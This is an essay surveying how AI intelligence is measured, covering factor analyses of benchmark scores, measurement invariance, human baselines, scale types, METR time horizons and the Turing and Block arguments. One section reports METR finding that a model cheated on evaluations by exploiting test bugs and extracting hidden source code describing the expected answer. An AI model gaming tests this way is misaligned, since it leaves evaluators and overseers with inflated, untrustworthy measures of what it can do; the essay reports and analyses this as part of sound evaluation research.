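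The psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2003 that a factor found by comparing people describes differences between people and need not be a part of any one person's mind. An engineer who compared cars would probably find that comfort, acceleration and braking go together, because expensive cars tend to be better at all three, but she would not find a part called "quality" in any of them. She would also overlook any part that was identical in every car, because it would not make their scores differ.

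Factor analysis can overlook human abilities in the same way. Almost every adult can tell her own words in a conversation from someone else's, so nearly everyone would get full marks on a test of this, and the test would contribute to no factor. A language model fails at something similar when its user wants only a summary of a document and it follows an instruction hidden in the text. An evaluator who bases her categories on differences between people can miss abilities that all people share but machines lack.

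Hendrycks and colleagues describe human cognition as an architecture of many distinct abilities, but factor analysis alone can't show that a person's mind has ten components. Studies of brain damage support some of the divisions, particularly between kinds of memory, but the theory rests mainly on comparisons between people. A defender can still treat the ten domains as a checklist of things educated adults can do, which requires no claim about the structure of the mind.

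### Factor analyses of AI models

Researchers have repeated Spearman's procedure with AI models in place of people. Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the differences in scores, well above the usual human figure.

They had also expected four of CHC theory's broad abilities to appear below the general factor: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. Their model with these four abilities gave impossible results, including negative variances. The model that did fit had the general factor and one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading.

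The category of fluid reasoning did not fit the models' results well. Ilić and Gignac had assigned three tests to it. Two consist of mathematical problems, and the third, HellaSwag, asks which sentence most plausibly continues a short scene. Models' scores on HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with their scores on the mathematical tests, but at 0.95 with their scores on WinoGrande, which Ilić and Gignac had classified as a reading test.

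However, Ilić and Gignac admit that these were not good tests of fluid reasoning. They also point out that reading and knowledge are hard to separate in people as well as in machines, citing a study of 6,701 schoolchildren that found a correlation of 0.91 between the two abilities.

More recent analyses have also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found only one factor across 156 models. Krakauer found one across 19 models with complete results on five tests. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found one large component and a second of borderline significance.

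| Analysis | Models | Tests | What it found | Share of the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor and one for knowledge and reading | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | At most 39 | One large component and one borderline | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component | 90% |

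The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Krakauer and Epoch AI used principal component analysis, a related method that does not separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Ilić and Gignac had no spatial tests, for example, and they suspect that the similarity of their tests inflated the general factor. An earlier study, by Ryan Burnell and others in 2023, found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

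Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested how well six possible structures fitted the answers of more than 4,000 models to six sets of questions. They preferred a structure with a general factor and a separate factor for each set. But when they randomly shuffled questions between the sets, the more flexible structures still fitted well. The names of the sets were therefore only a partial guide to which questions belonged together.

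Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose steadily with a model's size, meaning the number of adjustable settings it contains. Most of the narrower factors hardly changed with size, but some depended on training. Models trained to follow instructions scored higher on the factor specific to that skill and lower on the one specific to "soft reasoning", which involves working through long stories such as murder mysteries. Hardy and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between the two, which would be a machine counterpart to Gopnik's example of children.

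Krakauer looked for narrower groupings by removing the general component and seeing which correlations remained. Difficult mathematics still correlated positively with difficult science, and school arithmetic with programming, but seven of the ten correlations became negative. He takes the negative ones as evidence of specialisation beneath general intelligence, but the method itself produces some of them. When five tests contribute almost equally to a component, removing it leaves remainders that add up to almost zero, so their average correlation must be close to −1/4. Krakauer's average was −0.24, so the negative average is not evidence of specialisation, although the particular pairings may be real.

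None of these analyses recovered CHC theory's broad abilities, but most had little chance of doing so. Factor analysts usually want at least three tests for each factor, so ten domains would need about thirty tests, including tests of hearing, speed and long-term memory.

Models can show a strong general factor even if each is much better in some domains than in others. GPT-5's scores ranged from 0 to 100 across Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. Correlations depend on how models compare with one another, so they don't show strengths and weaknesses that all the models have in common. If every model scored zero on long-term memory storage, that domain would not correlate with any other, and factor analysis would not reveal the weakness.

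*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats models like people answering a test and tasks like the test's questions, but calls the analogy "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". On that reading, a factor summarises how models' scores vary together and need not be an ability that people also have.

### Why related models are a poor sample

A factor analysis of people usually assumes that each person is a separate piece of evidence. But many AI models are modified copies of a few others, so counting each copy separately adds little new evidence. Hardy and colleagues call this problem pseudo-replication.

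Suppose developers make 50 variants of a strong model and 50 of a weak one. The strong family averages 70 on both of two tests and the weak family averages 30. Within each family, scores on the two tests vary independently, with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between the families contributes a variance of 20² = 400 to each test, and the variation within them adds 10² = 100. Across all 100 models the correlation is therefore

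400 / (400 + 100) = 0.80.

This looks like strong evidence from 100 cases, but it comes entirely from the difference between two original models.

Ilić and Gignac tried to reduce this problem by removing near-duplicates, which they identified by similarities in scores, names and sizes. This cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave much the same results, which suggests that obvious copies had little effect. But models with different names and sizes can still have similar training data.

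Models are also connected over time, because developers design each new model to improve on earlier ones, often on the same published tests. Early models then do badly at everything and late ones do well, even if each improvement took separate work. When Krakauer removed the steady rise in scores over time, the share of his general component fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains part of the pattern, but not all.

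His results for shorter periods are less reliable. On a battery of four tests, the share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer suggests that models specialised in reasoning had begun to split the general factor, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this.

Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between scores on tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between tests from the same category. It warns that scores will tend to correlate when the models tested span many years, since a 2025 model scores higher than a 2019 one on almost any test.

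Even with a perfect sample, benchmark scores would not show whether they reflect one ability or several. Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores describes two possibilities that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

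Epoch AI's second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The component probably reflects what Anthropic chose to work on, as if a factor of human intelligence had turned out to be attendance at a particular school.

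Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that the general factor might only reflect a model's size and the amount of its training data, which may or may not amount to intelligence. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters, so size explains some of the factor but leaves much of it unexplained.

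### When a score means the same thing

If a person and a machine both score 70 on a reasoning test, it is tempting to conclude that they reason equally well. That follows only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same attribute in the same way in both groups. Psychologists usually check this with a model like the one Sühr and colleagues give for each question:

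Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ.

Xᵢ is the score on question i, and ξ is the attribute the test is supposed to measure. The loading λᵢ determines how much the score rises with the attribute, the intercept αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the score.

The check has three steps, each stricter than the one before:

| What must match | What a match permits |
|---|---|
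| Structure: the same questions group under the same factors | Using the same categories for both groups |
| Loadings: a given increase in the attribute raises each score equally in both groups | Comparing how the attribute relates to other things in each group |
| Intercepts: equal amounts of the attribute give equal expected scores | Comparing the two groups' levels |

A test can show that a machine has reached human level in reasoning only if its factor structure, loadings and intercepts are the same for machines as for people. Suppose the expected score is 20 + 10ξ for people, where ξ is reasoning ability, but 40 + 10ξ for machines, because some answers leaked into their training data. The structure and loadings match, but the intercepts differ, so a score of 70 means a reasoning ability of 5 in a person and 3 in a machine.

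*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) shows how the steps work in practice, though it compares men and women simulated by a language model, not people and machines. The fit of its statistical model, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.954 when only the structure had to match, 0.953 when the loadings also had to be equal, and 0.932 when the intercepts did too. By a common rule of thumb, a drop of more than 0.01 is a warning, and only the last drop was that large, so the test supported comparisons of structure and loadings better than comparisons of average scores.

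These checks cannot distinguish leaked answers from greater ability if both would raise a machine's score on every question in the same way. The intercepts will appear to match, and the machine will appear more able. The checks also need many test-takers in each group, because one system's single set of answers has no correlations to analyse. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on whether to treat a language model as one individual or as a population, since it can answer in the voice of many characters.

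A test may also fail to measure the same thing in two different machines. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's total score by training it further on law, but it would be absurd to say that this had made the model more generally intelligent.

### Human tests on language models

Much of the evidence on measurement invariance between people and language models comes from personality questionnaires. These show whether a human test keeps its structure when a machine takes it, although they do not measure ability.

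*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that the models it examined either lacked human personality or gave answers that did not reflect it as people's answers do. A later review of such studies, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), describes three models that tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers did not group into the five human traits, although a standard check of internal consistency gave good results.

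*GYROval* (2026) reports that Meyer and colleagues found the same tendency on a larger scale when they gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with statements like "I am talkative" tend to disagree with statements like "I am quiet", and the correlation between their answers to the two kinds of statement ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. For the models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. Response biases, such as a habit of agreeing, accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16% in people's.

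Average scores can conceal such failures. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer to every question can appear to have a normal human personality. Suppose a model always answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. If half the statements on the questionnaire are reversed, its answers to those count as 1, so its average is 3. That is within the range of averages for the five traits in one human sample, 2.89 to 3.66.

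Models can also differ from each other. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) gave five models a questionnaire about study habits whose underlying theory predicts five factors. Gemini's answers produced four factors, GPT's six and LLaMA's seven. Mistral's and Claude's each produced five, but Claude's did not match the human categories because one factor combined three of them.

Some evidence points the other way. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave models information about particular people and had them answer a personality questionnaire as those people would. One model, Gemma-4-31B, reproduced the human grouping of questions under every condition listed. Others often did so only after a few questions were removed, and one failed under one condition. Human tests can therefore help show how well a model imitates differences between people. This does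 not establish that the model has a personality of its own, and matching groups of questions satisfy only the first of the three requirements.

Developers can also prepare a machine for ability tests in ways no person could match. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) observes that programmers can solve the general form of an intelligence test themselves and write the solution into a program, so a high score reflects the programmers' reasoning. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to measure AI and should instead develop new ones for attributes on which AI systems differ. They still accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, and that comparing models' scores with people's can reveal something about what models can do.

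A defender could reply that strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* notes that experts disagree about whether comparisons between cultures require it, and that an index of human values does not meet it across countries. Rejecting every comparison that fails the strictest test would rule out many comparisons between people. But the case for leniency is stronger when the failures are small, and a change from about a tenth of the variation to more than four fifths is large.

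A proper check on ability tests would need data from many people and from many AI systems with separate origins. Google DeepMind's 2026 protocol would supply the human data, because it tests a large sample of people alongside the machine, but enough such AI systems are much harder to find.

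## Choosing the human standard and the scale

The standard a machine has to match could be the median adult, an educated adult, an expert, the best person in each field or humanity as a whole. Testing more people does not determine which standard to use, and the same score can meet some of them and fall short of others.

### Which people set the standard

Imagine a machine that gets 70% on a chemistry test and 70% on a Spanish test, in a country where few people speak Spanish. With some made-up human scores, the verdicts might look like this:

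| Human standard | Chemistry | Spanish | Does the machine match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 20% | 10% | Yes |
| Educated adult | 45% | 35% | Yes |
| Experts, each in their own field | 85% | 90% | No |
| The best person in each field | 97% | 99% | No |
| Humanity working together | 100% | 100% | No |

"Expert level" is ambiguous even in this small example, so two people could agree on all of the machine's scores and disagree about whether it had surpassed human experts. A typical chemist might get 85% in chemistry and 25% in Spanish, for an average of 55%, which is lower than the machine's. With enough subjects on the test, a machine could have a higher average than any living person and still score below the specialists in every subject.

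The two highest standards are too high for human-level intelligence, because no human meets them. They suit superintelligence better, and Bostrom defined superintelligence by comparison with the best human brains. But a standard based on the median can also be higher than it looks. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on even one of their ten faculties has a significant weakness. If people's scores on the faculties follow a bell curve and every pair correlates at 0.5, which is close to the usual figure for mental tests, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. The rest have a significant weakness by the same rule, so a machine with one might still be as capable as most people.

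Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human level" has no well-defined reference point. People differ in culture, education and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a set of tasks, a way to combine abilities, or how much time and equipment to allow. He concludes that the phrase is a "sociological comparison" that cannot define AGI. This is a good objection to the bare phrase, but it is weaker against a definition that names a population and the test conditions. The claim "outperforms 60% of these people on these tasks" is true or false, although the choice of people still has to be justified.

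Evaluators also have to find suitable people and test them properly. Suppose the true human average on a test is 70% and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. An evaluator who tests 25 people will get an average within about six points of the true one 19 times out of 20. A machine that scores 73% could therefore appear to be above or below the human average, depending on which people were tested.

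Readers can judge a human baseline only if the evaluators describe it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks evaluators to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the machine's. It also asks evaluators who have no human baseline to explain why. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists more general recommendations by Wei and colleagues (2025), with a checklist for making human baselines rigorous and transparent. These details can change a verdict because people who had no internet access, or little reason to try hard, will set a lower standard than the same people under better conditions.

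### What the numbers mean

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four types of scale by asking which changes to the numbers would preserve the information in them.

| Scale | Example | What the numbers show | Changes that preserve this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Which player is which | Any new numbers, if no two players share one |
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Order | Any change that keeps the order |
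| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
| Ratio | Length in metres | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive number |

The representational theory of measurement explains why scales differ in this way. On this theory, measuring something means assigning numbers so that relations between the numbers match relations between the things measured. A two-metre rod and a three-metre rod laid end to end reach as far as a five-metre rod, so adding the numbers represents joining the rods. Adding IQ scores has no similar meaning, because two people with an IQ of 70 are not together equivalent to one person with an IQ of 140.

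Averages of ordinal scores are unstable. If one system scores 4 and 4 on two tests and another scores 1 and 6, the first has the higher average, by 4 to 3.5. Squaring every score preserves their order, so on an ordinal scale the squares are just as accurate as the original scores. The first system now has 16 and 16, and the second has 1 and 36, so the second leads by 18.5 to 16. This can't happen with the rescalings an interval scale allows, such as doubling every score and adding three, which leaves the first system ahead by 11 to 10.

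Percentages like GPT-5's 57% are more than ordinal as counts of correct answers, since 40 correct answers are twice as many as 20. But someone with 40 correct answers need not have twice the ability of someone with 20, because the next 20 questions may be much harder or easier than the first 20. Adding up points is therefore a mistake only if the evaluator treats the total as an amount of intelligence. Stevens allowed that averaging ordinal scores often gives useful results, though the rules for ordinal scales forbid it. Some comparisons need only the order of the scores. If one system dominates another, scoring at least as high on every task and higher on at least one, it still does so after every score is squared.

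### What percentiles lose

Percentiles make different tests easier to compare, but they discard the distances between scores. If scores follow a bell curve, moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes about as many IQ points as moving from the 98th to the 99th, roughly four in each case. IQ points do not measure the true distances either, because test designers scale the scores to produce a bell curve.

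A machine's percentile can also change when its performance doesn't. Average performance on IQ tests in the United States rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. A machine that equalled the median American of 1950 would have been at about the 34th percentile by 1970.

Percentiles lose the most information above the best human, where they have the same defect as Hendrycks and colleagues' cap at human level. A machine that narrowly beats everyone in the sample gets the same top rank as one that solves problems no person ever could. Whether a machine beats everyone also depends heavily on the size of the sample. A machine that outperforms all but one person in 10,000 has a 99% chance of beating every member of a random sample of 100 people, but only a 37% chance with a sample of 10,000. This is one reason Burnell and colleagues do not require a system to match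 the highest human score. They note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

Chess uses Elo ratings, a scale that continues past the best human. The ratings are based on game results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points available in their games. Programs that no person can beat still win and lose against each other, so their ratings can keep rising. But this depends on chess having clear winners, and on the fact that a program that beats strong opponents usually beats weak ones too.

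### Michell's objection

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, argues that psychologists should have found out whether abilities are quantities before building instruments to measure them. A quantity has amounts that can be added and compared as ratios, whereas some attributes can only be ordered. Michell thinks psychologists assumed that abilities are quantities, and that Stevens helped them overlook this by defining measurement as assigning numerals according to rules. Under that definition, any scoring rule produces a measurement. In 2000 Michell called psychometrics a pathological science because its practitioners had accepted a hypothesis without testing it and then concealed that they had done so.

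The hypothesis is testable, even though nobody can lay two abilities end to end. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that order alone can provide evidence of a quantity, if two factors combine to produce a result. Here are the success rates of three imaginary systems on three sets of questions:

| | Hard set | Medium set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40% | 60% | 62% |
| System B | 50% | 62% | 70% |
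| System C | 64% | 65% | 80% |

Every system does better on easier questions, and C beats B and B beats A on every set. It looks as if each system has some amount of ability (a, b or c) and each set has some amount of easiness (h, m or e), and success rises with the sum of the two. But no such amounts exist. A does better on the medium set than B does on the hard set, so

a + m > b + h.

B does better on the easy set than C does on the medium set, so

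b + e > c + m.

If we add these and cancel b and m, we get a + e > c + h, so A should do better on the easy set than C does on the hard set. In fact A gets 62% and C 64%. The systems are perfectly ordered, but their success does not come from adding an amount of ability to an amount of easiness.

Psychometricians often reply with the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. They take a good fit between the model and the data as evidence that ability is a quantity. Michell points out a paradox. If people always answered correctly up to the limit of their ability and never beyond it, the data would show only who is better than whom, not by how much. The estimates of how much people differ therefore depend on people answering inconsistently, and it would be strange if removing the errors from a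 measurement left us with less information.

Michell has shown that hardly anyone has checked whether intelligence is a quantity, but not that it isn't one. Saying that a machine outperforms the median adult at reasoning requires only that levels of reasoning can be ranked. Anyone who says that a machine is 57% of the way to AGI also needs the distances between levels to be measurable, and so has to answer Michell's objection.

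### How scientists learned to measure temperature

It may be too strict to demand proof that an attribute is a quantity before anyone measures it. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang shows that the makers of early thermometers could not have met this demand. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. To check that, you need to know the temperature at each mark, which requires a thermometer you already trust.

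Scientists escaped this circle gradually. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, and built thermoscopes, instruments that showed which of two things was hotter without giving a number. Thermoscopes agreed with people's sensations often enough that scientists came to trust them somewhat, and then used them to correct those sensations. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives the same reading beside each hand. Later instruments had fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, and numbers in between.

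In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without first knowing the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air thermometers. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used a theory of heat to define temperature, and scientists used this definition to correct air thermometers. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage relies on an imperfect earlier one and then improves on it.

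Intelligence testing has gone through some similar stages. Early testers compared their results with teachers' opinions of their pupils, and the tests later corrected some of those opinions. The high correlations between versions of g from different sets of tests are a little like the agreement Regnault found between thermometers. But a high correlation shows mainly that two tests put people in nearly the same order. Readings from two thermometers could correlate at 0.99 and still differ by several degrees at the top of the scale, which is the fault Regnault found in mercury thermometers.

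Physical laws also guided improvements in measuring temperature. When a hot object touches a cold one, heat flows until both reach the same temperature, and two objects that are each in balance with a third are in balance with each other. Psychologists have found no such law for intelligence. Machines pose a more basic problem. Different thermoscopes at least ranked two objects the same way by how hot they were, but if a machine is better than a person at chemistry and worse at noticing jokes, different tests will rank the two differently. Chang's history therefore gives more hope for measuring one narrow ability, where tests produce the same ranking, than for measuring intelligence as a whole.

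### Operationalism and construct validity

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman gave a more radical response to such problems, arguing that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are two concepts, even if the measurements agree. Bridgman wanted to stop physicists from assuming that a familiar concept would still apply in unfamiliar conditions. His warning is relevant to AI because giving an IQ test to a language model is a new operation, even if the questions are the same.

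Psychologists associate operationalism with Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that intelligence is what the tests test. Boring meant this as a starting point until further research allowed a better definition. As a final definition, it would make it impossible to improve an intelligence test. The same approach to temperature would make Regnault's work pointless, because his mercury and air thermometers would have measured different attributes and neither could have been more accurate than the other.

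In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl offered psychologists another approach, in which a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other things. Anxious people should have a faster pulse, for example, and most people should be more anxious before an operation than after it. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores show these relations. If they don't, the test or the theory may be wrong, and researchers can revise either, much as the users of thermometers did.

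In 2004, Borsboom and two colleagues who had written about factors with him in 2003 rejected this account. They argued that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, school year and reading speed because all of them increase with age. A "vocabulary test" that measured feet would therefore satisfy many of the expected relations, but it would not be a vocabulary test, because learning words does not make feet grow.

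Cronbach and Meehl could reply that a fuller network would rule out the shoe test, since adults with big feet don't know more words. But Borsboom's requirement explains more directly why leaked answers spoil a reasoning test. The leak, rather than reasoning, causes the high score. The requirement is also hard for a test of general intelligence to meet. In Thomson's account, overlapping bits of skill produce a general factor without any general ability that could cause the scores.

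### Human time as a unit

Time has a true zero and equal units, so it might seem to avoid the problems with test scores. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, uses time to measure how well AI systems carry out software tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR arrives at this number. It had 228 tasks, each with a program to score the result. Software engineers attempted the tasks, usually about four times each, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours would give two hours. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid times, often because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's value instead. Each AI system then attempted the tasks several times, and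 METR fitted a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α is higher for better systems, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4.8 and β is 0.6, that is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 52 minutes.

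Although time is measured on a ratio scale, a system with twice the time horizon need not be twice as capable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's figures for two models from the winter of 2025–26. At 50% success, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, twice GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours. At 80% success, their horizons are nearly equal, at 70 and 66 minutes respectively.

Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results better than the straight line did on tasks that were not used to fit it. Nguyen and Fithian used the instrument's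 own data to improve it, which is the kind of progress Chang describes.

They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's original plot, more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR may have measured software ability rather well but labelled it in slightly wrong units. However, the direct estimates come from a Rasch model, which assumes the additive structure that Michell wants psychologists to test. Nguyen and Fithian include a question about this assumption in their checklist for construct validity, but they assume it holds.

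Measuring tasks in human hours still requires choosing whose hours to use. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. If specialists were ten times faster at everything, a ten-hour horizon would become a one-hour horizon, but the growth rate would stay the same because every horizon would shrink by the same factor. If their speed advantage were greater on long tasks than on short ones, growth would look slower when measured in their hours.

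### Three values for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

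| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Each of the three treatments can skew the result. Counting a cheat as a failure underrates a model that could also have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives finding the answer key the same credit as writing the program. Leaving it out assumes the remaining tasks are typical, and here it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

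A strict operationalist would have to say that the three values measure three different attributes and that none of them is wrong. METR instead said that none was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Cronbach and Meehl would have handled a suspicious score the same way. On Borsboom's account, the problem with the highest value is that skill at finding bugs in the test caused much of it, and the horizon is supposed to measure a different skill.

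METR was also running out of hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could show its upper limit. METR responded in November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

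The update also included tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on automatically scored software tasks therefore does not mean that a model can do whatever a person does in a week.

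How well human time predicts difficulty for AI depends on the kind of work. Nguyen and Fithian found that it is a good predictor for METR's software tasks, but they cite other research in which it was a poor one for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October, on the company's own research, its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On that work, a 50% horizon would be a few hours at most, far short of a week.

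Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He puts the horizon at about nine minutes for real work at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that estimates in METR's style are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. Even a tenfold difference between specialists and general programmers would explain only part of that gap. He based his estimates on another capability index instead of running METR's tasks, so the exact multiples are uncertain. But OpenAI's own breakdown shows that success depends heavily on the type of task. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

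## Inferring intelligence from performance

A machine that matches suitable people on suitable tasks, as measured on a sound scale, might still lack the abilities that people use to get those scores. A machine that has an ability may also fail a test of it for some unrelated reason.

### Turing's proposal

Turing's 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", opens with the question of whether machines can think. He considered this too unclear to discuss, so he asked instead how often a machine would fool the judge in his imitation game, which a trial could answer. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge, after five minutes of typed questions, would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person. According to an article by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, researchers there found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human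 73% of the time, much more often than they took the real people for human.

Turing thought that success in the imitation game would be good enough reason to say that a machine thinks. We can't observe other people's thoughts, so we go by what they say and do, and he saw no reason to demand more of a machine. He accepted that a thinking machine might fail, because it might think so differently from us that a judge would spot it. He did not define intelligence. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in Turing's paper after the title.

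### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no ability to converse, however impressive, is enough for intelligence. He first repaired Turing's test so that his objection would not depend on its smaller faults. One fault is that if "intelligent" meant "passes the test", a machine that passed by luck would be intelligent. Another is that human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If you told it that your father was afraid of everybody, the reply might be a question about what else your father brought to mind. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

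Block therefore removed the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that we can say what counts as a sensible reply. He redefined intelligence in conversation as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose the word "capacity" because an intelligent person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has that capacity.

He then described a machine that satisfies this definition. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. He imagined a team of programmers with unlimited time and money recording every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. They might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its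 second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. So two systems could have the same capacity to converse although only one was intelligent. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

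Block denies that this rules out every machine, even though people program them all. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could give replies that none of its designers had thought of, and the intelligence behind them would be its own. He doesn't require machines to think as we do, either. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds processed information differently. Block excludes only one way of producing replies, though he admits he can't say exactly what richer kind of processing is needed for intelligence.

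He also argues that we already use the concept in this way. In his example, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but once we know where Jones gets them, we stop taking them as evidence that he is brilliant.

### Whether an impossible machine matters

Block borrows an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposes, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100. The number of possible conversations is then

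(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

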